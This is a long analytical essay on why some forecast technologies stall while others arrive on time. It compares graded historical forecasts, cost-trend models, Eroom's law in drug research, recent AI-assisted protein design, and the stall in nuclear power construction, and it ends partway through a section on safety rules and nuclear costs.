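# Why some forecast technologies stall while others arrive on time

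## Which technology forecasts came true

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, and by when. Companies mostly forecast a few years ahead. Armies and research funders sometimes look twenty or thirty years out, and a handful of these long-range forecasts are now old enough to check. The best known is a list of one hundred technical innovations in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who called them "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded after working as a nuclear strategist at RAND.

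The list is useful for comparing fields because the same two people wrote all of it, every forecast has the same deadline, and the subjects range from office computers to human hibernation. Most of the computing forecasts came true by 2000, while about half or more of those in every other field did not, so forecasters of the 1960s were not equally overoptimistic about everything.

### The 1967 list, graded

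In Albright (2002), *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, eight experts from industry and academia independently graded each forecast on the list from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come about, a 2 ("Okay") a good one that had come about, a 3 "Not Yet", a 4 ("Oops") a plainly wrong one, and a 5 "What were they thinking?". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. This rule is fairly strict, since a forecast that seven experts graded "Okay" and the eighth graded "Not Yet" would not count as accurate.

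About 45% of the hundred forecasts were correct. Albright then sorted all hundred into nine fields: computers and communication, aerospace, defence, materials, health, biotechnology and agriculture, infrastructure and transportation, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in every other field.

The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and a wide range of uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence, and nuclear explosives as a tool for excavation, mining and power generation. These forecasts seem to have failed for different reasons.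 Nobody in 1967 knew how to make a person hibernate, but nuclear explosives already worked, so an inability to build them can't explain why they weren't adopted for these uses.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each of their hundred items, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers two readings of this. The milder is that they gave most of the items perhaps a 65 to 90 per cent chance each, and the harsher is that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen.

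Muehlhauser leans towards the harsher reading because the book follows with a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If Kahn and Wiener thought everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each item on the first a probability above 83%. They would then have been grossly overconfident, since the success rate was 45%. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a review of calibration studies in which untrained people answered general-knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty. When they claimed to be 90% sure, they were right 70 to 80% of the time.

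Kahn and Wiener can be partly defended. Their book disclaims any attempt to "predict" particular aspects of the future, though Muehlhauser takes the disclaimer to cover its broad scenarios rather than the list. About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication came true, which is close to the confidence that the list implies, but they extended the same optimism to fields where it was badly wrong.

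*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Subject knowledge therefore seems a poor general explanation for why forecasters did better on computing than on medicine or transport.

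### Military forecasts for 2020

A single list by two authors could be a fluke. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) provides a second test. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, searched 1990s publications for forecasts of military technology in 2020. They chose five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army planning project and a war novel, and drew 81 statements from them, such as "a mortar round will be precision guided".

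Ten senior Army scientists, all civilians with doctorates, judged the statements within their own fields and produced 637 assessments. A forecast counted as true if, anywhere in the developed world, the system was on sale, was in use even experimentally, or had reached technology readiness level 8, which means that an actual system had been built and had passed qualification tests. Forecasts could also receive partial marks between 0 and 1. Where the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable.

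The average score was 0.76, which is high for forecasts of this length. The categories differed widely.

| Category | Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | Information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Information | 0.94 |
| Command and control | Information | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | Physical | 0.75 |
| Protection | Physical | 0.67 |
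| Vehicles and other platforms | Physical | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | Physical | 0.50 |

The 38 information forecasts averaged 0.87 and the 43 physical ones averaged 0.65. A gap this large is unlikely to arise by chance. The probability is 0.4% if half-true forecasts count as successes and 3.5% if they do not.

The lowest score in the table, near one half for weapons against visible targets, is partly the result of contradictory forecasts. One source expected lasers on combat aircraft and another expected no laser weapons on aircraft, and the sources split in the same way over electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could be right. Leaving out these four of the nine forecasts would raise the physical average to about 0.7, still well below 0.87. Sorting the forecasts by military purpose may well understate the gap, because several of the "physical" forecasts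 concern guidance and automatic target recognition, which depend largely on sensing and computing.

Kott and Perconti also set an easier test than Albright did. They asked whether the technology existed in working form, because an army often fields a new weapon only when a war requires it. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research succeeds" into "will be available". So 0.76 and 45% are not comparable as overall grades. Information technologies can still be compared with the rest within each study, and the difference is in the same direction in both.

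### How far ahead

How far ahead a forecast looks might matter as much as its subject. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast had three years' leeway each way. According to Kott and Perconti's account of the results, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking eleven years or more ahead.

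A later study casts doubt on how general this steep drop is. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up commissioned by Open Philanthropy, applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts of ten years or more. The forecasts came from documents dated 1964 to 2000 and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty, and 36% beyond twenty. Technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 14% in the earlier study. However, the two samples differ, and the earlier study excluded horizons beyond twenty years as outliers. Forecasts seem to get worse over the first decade or so, but there is little sign that they keep getting worse after that.

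Both studies found that forecast dates were too early about as often as they were too late. However, this comparison requires the date on which the event occurred, so it excludes technologies that never arrived, the cases that matter most here. The result therefore does not show that forecasters have no bias towards optimism.

Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robotics were again more accurate than others, but the researchers could not explain why from their data.

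### Why the grades are hard to interpret

The most serious gap in this work is the lack of a baseline. Nobody in 1967 polled other experts on the same hundred items, so there is no way to know how surprising each would have seemed. Pervasive business use of computers may have seemed likely, while human hibernation surely seemed far-fetched. If the computing forecasts were generally more cautious, they would have scored better even if all fields had advanced equally fast. The same pattern appears with different forecasters in different decades, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation but doesn't rule it out, because forecasters in general may be more cautious about computing than about medicine.

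Vague wording is a second problem. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives examples from 1964. One was a forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. As the internet grew, this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another was a forecast of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or several common ones. Mullins found a forecast from the same year that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984. Soldiers had had the bazooka since 1942, so the researchers assumed they had misunderstood the prediction.

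When a forecast is vague, its score depends heavily on the grader's judgment. Albright's eight panellists differed greatly in how many of the hundred forecasts they thought had come true. Graders have disagreed even more about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions are often said to be 86% accurate. Dan Luu, a critic of futurists' methods, went through the list behind that figure and arrived at 7%. Given such disagreement, the difference between a score of 45% and one of 55% is not reliable. The difference between 80% and less than 50% is more reliable because both scores came from the same panel using the same scale, and a harsh or lenient grader would tend to shift them together.

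These studies also leave out technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them, which Kott and Perconti consider perhaps the most profound limitation of their own paper. The studies were also not designed to find causes. Muehlhauser concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from the whole body of work, partly because very few studies allow a confident inference about why some forecasts were more accurate than others. Albright offers a cause, the steady improvement in computing that was already visible in 1967, but the grades alone cannot confirm it. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap in their own results "far from obvious".

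### Stalls, and four explanations for them

Forecasts are hard to grade partly because people confuse development, the work that makes a technology function, with deployment, which puts it to use. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Deployment can take as long as development, even when nothing in particular has gone wrong. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls attending a talk in 1987 that showed a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich, and riding in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012. By 2026 Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. Brooks estimates that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes twenty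 years or more to spread.

A technology has stalled if it is still absent, or only marginally used, well after the date informed people forecast for it. It has arrived on time if it works and people are using it by about that date. Both definitions require a forecast, so a technology that nobody expected cannot stall. Slow spread alone does not show that something has blocked a technology, because one that takes forty years has not stalled if the forecast was forty years.

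People usually attribute stalls to one of four causes: scientific difficulty, regulation, ethics or lack of investment. Those who cite scientific difficulty say the technology was harder to make than forecasters supposed, and that neither permission nor money would have produced it on schedule. Others say that legal restrictions, and the time and cost of complying with them, held back a technology that worked or soon would have. Those who cite ethics say that researchers, doctors or the public thought the technology was wrong and declined to pursue it, sometimes when no law forbade it. Others say that potential investors did not expect to earn enough from the work.

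The choice between these matters for forecasting how rules would affect frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. For example, if a government proposed to require a licence for any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, forecasters would need to estimate how much later the next generation of models would arrive. They have little direct experience to go on, so they turn to older technologies that were regulated and came late or not at all.

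Those cases support a large estimate only if the rules caused the lateness. Gene therapy, for instance, arrived late, and regulators watched it closely throughout, but their scrutiny may not have caused the delay. If the main obstacle was the science, the same rules might barely delay a technology whose science is moving quickly. If ethical concerns caused the delay, a forecaster should pay more attention to what AI researchers are willing to build than to the wording of a statute. If the obstacle was money, a forecaster should ask whether a licensing scheme would lower investors' expectations of frontier AI enough to change what they spend.

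## The view that the technology itself sets the pace

People who attribute stalls to scientific difficulty usually start with how a technology is built and tested. Engineers improved computers mainly by shrinking a known component, the transistor, and fitting more of them onto a chip. Shrinking transistors also made them faster, cheaper to make and less power-hungry. Engineers can test a finished chip quickly, and nobody is harmed if it fails. Firms can also work on different parts at the same time, with one improving memory while another improves hard disks.

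Drug developers have few of these advantages. Nobody designed the human body, so they have no plan to consult when a treatment does something unexpected. A drug that alters one process often alters others. Only trials in people are conclusive, and they can take years.

About 80% of the 1967 computing forecasts were correct, which Albright attributed to steady improvement already under way. On the technical view, medicine had no comparable steady improvement.

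### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its original form, Moore's law was a prediction by Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, in the best-known version every two years. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt)

Here p(t) is the cost after t years and μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost. A μ of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year.

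Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft production and ties cost to experience instead of time:

c(y) = c(1) · y^(−α)

Here y is the number of units made so far, and each doubling of y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.8 as a typical value of this multiplier, so the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th.

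Wright's law and Moore's law produce the same cost curve if production grows by a steady percentage each year, so it is hard to tell from past data which one is at work. An earlier comparison found that they forecast about equally well. The difference would matter to anyone trying to slow a technology down, because limiting production also slows the fall in cost under Wright's law, while under Moore's law, taken literally, the cost keeps falling regardless of how much is produced.

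### How well cost trends predict the future

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far such trends can be trusted. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's value is last year's value, plus the steady drift μ, plus a random shock n(t) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the forecast starts from the new, higher cost and does not return to the old trend line.

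Their data covered the costs of 66 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware, household goods, foods and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. They then used hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at some past date and checking the result against what happened. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes in cost. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead.

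If the random-walk model is right, the expected squared error of a forecast of log cost is approximately:

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The horizon τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of data behind the forecast. The first term, τ, reflects shocks that accumulate over time. The second, τ²/m, arises because the forecaster has to estimate the drift, and the effect of an error in that yearly rate grows with each year of the forecast.

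For example, suppose σ is 0.1 and a forecaster with 20 years of data looks 10 years ahead. The expected squared error is 0.01 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.15. Its square root is about 0.39, and e^0.39 is about 1.5, so the true cost will typically be within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast. If the cost has been falling by 10% a year, the forecast is 37% of today's level, and the typical range is 25% to 54%.

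The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that better-than-average years tend to follow one another. When they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at almost every horizon up to twenty years. In the worked example, the same correction raises the typical error from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.7. Progress more than eleven years out may also have been slower than forecast, though the data at that range are thin.

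The rates of improvement differed enormously. The table converts some of Farmer and Lafond's estimates into percentages.

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Volatility (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disk drives | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | −39% | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −36% | 0.38 |
| Solar modules | −10% | 0.15 |
| Low-density polyethylene | −10% | 0.06 |
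| Nuclear electricity | +14% | 0.22 |

Computing improved unusually fast, but not unusually steadily. Outside computer hardware and DNA sequencing, no technology in the data improved by more than about 11% a year. A typical yearly shock to the cost of transistors equaled about half a year of progress, roughly the same as for polyethylene, a common plastic.

The faster a technology improves, the less a forecaster's error delays its arrival. Suppose a forecaster in 1967 underestimated by a factor of ten how cheap computing had to become before some application was practical. At the transistor's rate of improvement, the application would arrive less than five years late. With a technology that improves by 10% a year, the same mistake would make it 23 years late. This seems to me the best technical explanation of the gap in Albright's grades, because it works even if the people forecasting computing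 had no better judgment than the others.

However, these data can't explain stalls directly. Technologies that nobody makes, such as human hibernation, have no price series, and Farmer and Lafond also set aside the 13 technologies that were not clearly improving. One of these was nuclear power. Engineers design reactors from known parts, but that was evidently not enough to make nuclear electricity cheaper. Its cost rose, and for several decades forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

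### Why designs with interdependent parts improve slowly

Farmer and Lafond measured the differences in speed without explaining them. McNerney and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the parts of a design depend on one another. In their model, a technology consists of a number of components, each with its own cost, and a change to one component also changes the costs of certain others. An attempt at innovation works as follows:

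1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that a change to it would affect, including itself.
3. Draw a new cost at random for every component in this group.
4. Keep the changes if the group's total cost has fallen, and otherwise discard them.

When each component affects only itself, any improvement to it counts. When it affects nine others, a better version is useless if it makes the rest worse by more than it saves. The larger the group, the rarer the draws that lower the total, and they get rarer still as the design improves. McNerney and colleagues show that cost eventually falls as a power of the number of attempts, as in Wright's law, with the exponent:

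α = 1/(γd)

The design complexity, d, is in the simplest case the number of components that each change affects. The number γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1 and each change affects only one component, the total number of attempts must double to halve the cost. The total must grow eightfold if each change affects three components, and about a thousandfold if each affects ten.

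The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate of improvement. A design with many parts can improve quickly as long as each part can change without disturbing many others, which may be why modern chips have kept improving despite having so many components.

In a realistic design, some components are more interconnected than others. The slowest-improving component eventually dominates the cost, and the whole technology can improve only as fast as that component does. If there is just one such bottleneck, the model produces long periods of flat costs broken by sudden drops. This makes it risky to infer causes from timing. A technology held back by one hard-to-improve component can appear stalled for a decade and then improve suddenly, and observers will be tempted to credit whatever law or funding programme changed the year before.

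In the model, progress depends on the number of attempts rather than the number of years, so the speed of testing matters as well as design complexity. Two equally complex technologies will progress at very different rates if one allows a thousand attempts a year and the other allows one every five years. Medicine seems to be at a disadvantage in both complexity and testing speed.

Applying the model to medicine is only an analogy, though. The model describes the falling cost of a product that already works, and drug developers usually don't have one yet. It also assumes that inventors try changes at random, whereas real engineers use what they know. McNerney and colleagues proposed testing the model by measuring the design complexity of many technologies and comparing it with their historical rates of improvement, but they did not carry out the test. They also warned that γ is hard to measure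 independently. I find the model persuasive as an account of why interdependence slows progress, but it gives no estimate of how much of the gap between computing and medicine interdependence explains.

### Eroom's law

Drug research has moved in the opposite direction to computing. In 2012 Jack Scannell, an analyst of drug companies, and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" backwards:

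N(t) = N(0) · 2^(−t/9)

At this rate of halving, the number of drugs per dollar falls about a hundredfold in sixty years, which matches the figure Scannell gives for 1950 to 2010 in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. The number of drugs approved each year did not fall over the long run. It ranged between 20 and 30 until about 2010 and has roughly doubled since.

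Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes, which Lubroth summarises in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. They called the first "better than the Beatles" because a new drug has to compete with all the good old ones, most of which are now cheap generics, much as a new band would struggle if the Beatles' records were nearly free. The "cautious regulator" tightens requirements after each drug scandal and rarely loosens them. "Throw money at it" is the industry's habit of responding to problems with more staff and bigger budgets. The "basic research–brute force bias" is a tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and automated screening of huge numbers of compounds raise the odds that a drug will work in people.

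Of the four causes proposed for Eroom's law, only the brute-force bias is plainly about science. The other three concern competition, regulation and management, so the law supports the technical view less than people tend to assume when they cite it as proof that biology is hard. Scannell still considers all four causes broadly correct for 1950 to 2010, though he would now rename the "cautious regulator" because he thinks regulators reflect what the wider society expects.

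Scannell's later work gives more weight to the technical explanation. It concerns predictive validity, which is how closely the ranking of possible drugs in a laboratory model, such as a mouse with a version of a disease, matches their ranking in patients. Around 90% of drug projects fail in humans, and Scannell points out that nearly all of these presumably did well in the mice and cells in which researchers first tested them. He calculates that raising the correlation between results in a model and results in patients by just 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times as many compounds.

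This would explain how research tools could become vastly cheaper while drugs became more expensive. Companies got better at testing large numbers of compounds, but the models they used were poor at predicting how patients would respond. It would also explain why the problem got worse. Researchers had good animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure, and found good drugs with them. Those drugs are now cheap generics, so there is little money in competing with them, and research has shifted towards diseases with bad models, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers. If Scannell is right, the science is harder partly because of earlier success, and the scientific problems the industry faces depend on economics.

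The decline appears to have stopped around 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars have been roughly flat since then. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, from the investor's newsletter The Century of Biology, describes the decline as continuing, but Scannell's own account seems the better guide to his measure. Part of the improvement comes from drugs for rare diseases, so each new drug has fewer eligible patients. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug firms and more than 80,000 trials, also found that efficiency had stabilised, but it found no sustained recovery because so many drugs still fail in late trials.

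All of these trends depend on counting approvals, which is a crude measure. A vaccine that protects billions of people from COVID-19 counts the same as a drug that is slightly better than its predecessor. Approvals today are also based on different evidence from those in the 1960s. These problems are too small to fully explain a hundredfold decline, but they are a reason not to read much into small changes since 2010.

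### DNA sequencing as a test

DNA sequencing became cheap faster than computing did, which counts against the idea that biology itself is the obstacle. In Farmer and Lafond's data, which start in 2001, the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell by an average of 57% a year. Over the twelve years of the series, that amounts to a fall of more than twenty-thousandfold, compared with about four-hundredfold at the transistor's average rate. Sequencing costs also fell much more erratically than transistor costs, with yearly shocks almost as large as the trend.

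This fits the technical view if the view is that a technology's pace depends on whether developers can check an attempt quickly and reliably. A sequencing machine handles biological material, but people designed the machine, and they can check how well it reads DNA. Its makers can run it on DNA whose sequence they already know, count the errors, and adjust the chemistry or the software before trying again. They don't need to wait years to see whether a patient gets better.

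Many people expected cheap sequencing to bring cures with it. When scientists announced the near-completion of the human genome in 2000, President Bill Clinton said that humankind was about to gain "immense, new power to heal". Ten years later, *The great DNA letdown* (Duncan, 2010) described some advances, including powerful drugs for certain cancers, but *Nature*'s editors judged that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Several of the genomics companies that had raised billions of dollars around 2000 had gone bankrupt, been sold or changed direction.

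Changing biology had turned out to be a different problem from measuring it. Common diseases such as diabetes rarely result from a single faulty gene that a drug can correct, and the environment also plays a part. Even when a single gene is the cause, replacing it requires a vector to carry genetic material into the patient's cells, and vectors had problems of their own.

Still, cheap sequencing did eventually help. According to The Century of Biology, drugs are two to three times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence supports the mechanism they act on. Scannell also credits genetics with part of the rise in approvals since 2010, mostly in rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, where researchers can build models that predict well. The people who expected a revolution by 2010 were right that the information would be useful, but wrong about the date and about which diseases would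 benefit first.

Supporters of the regulatory explanation can attribute sequencing's success to lighter regulation. A laboratory can buy a faster sequencing machine without first running a trial in thousands of patients, but a company can't sell a drug without one. Sequencing was therefore both easier to test than drugs and far less regulated. Its success refutes the idea that biological technologies are always slow, but it doesn't show which difference mattered more.

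### Whether AI is removing biology's difficulty

Technical difficulty could become a weaker explanation for future stalls in medicine if AI can predict what a change to the body will do. The most recent evidence is mainly about designing molecules. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task previously done by specialised biology models.

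In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 had to design very small proteins that would bind to one of five human proteins, including PD-L1, a common target of cancer drugs. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a partner company tested 322 designs and found evidence of binding in 35, or 10.9%, with some successes for every target. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026) compares this result with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, but the two figures come from different experiments.

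In a second experiment, GPT-6 models modified existing molecules. They redesigned the binding regions of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), and 128 of the 182 new versions bound their targets. They also redesigned fragments of five antibodies already used as treatments, and 179 of the 272 new versions still bound.

These are impressive results for a model that wasn't built for biology, and the success rates will probably rise. But binding is an early step. A protein can bind perfectly to its target and still do nothing for the disease, or cause harm elsewhere in the body. In Scannell's terms, OpenAI has made it easier to produce good candidates but hasn't shown that anyone can better predict which of them will help patients.

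Drug development costs support the same conclusion. The Century of Biology cites a 2024 report for the US health department, which estimated that work before human trials makes up about 7% of the out-of-pocket cost of developing a drug, and the clinical phases about 68%. If AI made the early work free, companies would save only that 7%, but if it doubled the share of drugs that succeed in trials, they would need about half as many candidates for each approval. Most of the potential gain therefore comes from choosing better drugs, which is the harder problem.

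There is some evidence of better choices. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' drug programmes with and without AI. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase I, the first and smallest human trials, which mainly test safety. That was substantially higher than the rate for similar programmes without AI. In Phase II, which gives the first serious evidence of whether a drug works, the two groups did about equally well.

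Roland considers the Phase II result good news because it means AI is not just getting weak drugs through Phase I, only for them to fail in Phase II. I agree, but I would also expect this result if AI were improving molecules more than the understanding of disease. Most of the AI programmes in the comparison used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. The sample is small, and there are too few Phase III results to analyse. Across the industry, success rates have not changed, and total development times have lengthened to match the longest of the past decade.

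If AI makes promising molecules cheap to design while trials stay slow, testing should become even more of a bottleneck. Scannell told Lubroth that when one step of drug research becomes cheaper and others remain bottlenecks, the companies that control those bottlenecks may earn more, while the returns from the whole system change relatively little.

Scannell argued early on that AI would raise the industry's overall productivity only modestly in the near term, because the data on poorly treated diseases are so bad. He now calls many of the new tools extremely useful, and is enthusiastic about companies that begin with human data or realistic models of disease and use AI to get more out of them. He objects to companies that train AI on poor disease models, which he says only "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

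Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that clinical trials might take about one year if AI completely solved the prediction problem. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A company that is sure its drug works still has to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results.

Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model of it, a rat without ovaries, and about 84% of Phase III trials for it succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. A trial has to show that the drug prevents fractures, which are infrequent even among patients at high risk, so it typically enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 people, takes three to five years, and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

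Better prediction alone would not shorten such an osteoporosis trial, but human biology is not the only reason for the long wait. Regulators have required evidence about fractures, which takes longer to gather than evidence about bone density. Researchers spent twelve years trying to qualify bone density as a substitute measure. Teslo blames that delay on scattered trial data, weak funding and a slow, opaque regulatory process, not on a lack of scientific capability.

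## The view that regulation causes stalls

The effect of regulation on osteoporosis drugs is hard to judge, because nobody knows which of the untested ones would work. Nuclear power is easier to judge, because the technology worked and its deployment still stalled. The first reactor began supplying a grid in 1954, and forecasters in the 1970s projected between 913 and 1,722 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000. In 2015 the world had 383 GW, according to *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017).

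In some countries, nuclear power stalled because voters or the government rejected it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, describes how Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster. Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990, and 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones in a second referendum in 2011. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last of them in 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing the first half of them caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution and added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion a year.

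A government can clearly stop a working technology by banning it. Italy and Germany shut down reactors that still worked, while France went on getting most of its electricity from similar ones. The United States is a more disputed case, because it never banned nuclear power and still uses it for about a fifth of its electricity. Yet only two reactors begun there since 1978 have come into use, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

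### How rules could price a technology out

Heninger argues that the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) caused the stall in American nuclear power by adding ever stricter safety rules. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much.

Rules add work to nuclear construction. American builders must document every weld, cable and component, and must record any deviation and usually correct it before they continue. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke cites a 2010 estimate by NRC staff that these quality-assurance rules add 15 to 25% to construction costs, which is far too little to explain a ninefold rise. Heninger considers rules that change during construction especially damaging, since a builder may have to redesign or tear out finished work.

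Delay also increases the interest a utility pays. If it borrows at 8% and spends the money evenly over the construction period, interest adds about 23% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build, and about 68% if the plant takes 12 years.

As plants get more expensive, utilities order fewer of them. Under Wright's law, costs stop falling when production stops. Suppliers close and experienced workers leave. The next plant is expensive because nobody has built one recently, which discourages the next buyer. If this is right, relaxing the rules later would not quickly undo the damage.

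Some evidence supports this last step. According to the Cato Institute's *Next Nuclear Renaissance*, promoters of newer reactor designs promised the Bush and Blair governments that these would cost $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt and take no more than four years to build. By 2020 the estimated cost of the new Vogtle reactors had reached about $11,000 per kilowatt. In France, Flamanville 3 took 17 years to reach the grid. *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, blames lost industrial expertise, along with poor organisation and a very complex design.

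### Learning rates before and after the reversal

Lang measured when the trend in reactor costs turned, using data from seven countries that cover 58% of the power reactors ever built. He used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant had been built in a single night. For each country, he fitted one Wright's law curve to the years before the turning point and another to the years after.

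| Country | Before the reversal | After the reversal | After, by the country's own capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −23% | +94% | +102% |
| Germany | −28% | +82% | +62% |
| Japan | −35% | +56% | +35% |
| India | −7% | +54% | +8% |
| France | −34% | +28% | +10% |
| Canada | −27% | +23% | +20% |
| South Korea | – | −33% | −12% |

The first two columns show the change in cost with each doubling of the world's cumulative nuclear capacity, and the last uses each country's own capacity. South Korea started building in 1972, so it has no figure for the earlier period. In the United States, two doublings raised costs almost fourfold at the new rate, whereas they would have cut costs by about 40% at the old rate.

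The American trend turned in the late 1960s, about a decade before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident can't have started the rise. Other countries followed a few years later. Lang doesn't investigate the causes, but suggests the root cause was probably growing public concern about safety from the mid-1960s and the political and regulatory response to it.

Lang also calculates that if the early trend had continued, American reactors would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015 instead of $3,881. The $349 estimate is hard to believe because it is half the cost of the cheapest gas plants in Heninger's figures and depends on a trend of about fifteen years continuing for another forty-five.

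The early fall in costs may not reflect learning. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) criticise the data set that Lang used. The American reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s were demonstration plants, many producing only tens of megawatts, and costs per kilowatt can fall simply because reactors get bigger. The decline continued with 600 to 800 megawatt plants sold on turnkey contracts between 1964 and 1967, but a turnkey price is what the supplier agreed to charge, which may be less than the plant cost to build. Koomey and colleagues think these early plants are a poor guide to the cost of building 1,000-megawatt reactors after 1970.

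Lost learning can explain why American costs stayed high, but not why they rose in the first place. If builders stop gaining experience, costs should stop falling, but they shouldn't rise ninefold. Costs also rose while utilities were still building dozens of reactors, so something was raising the cost of each new plant faster than experience could lower it.

### How much of the rise was due to safety rules

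In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues investigated why American nuclear plants had become more expensive to build. They first checked whether the rising average hid some designs that had become cheaper, but found that costs rose within all four of the standard designs that builders had repeated most. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

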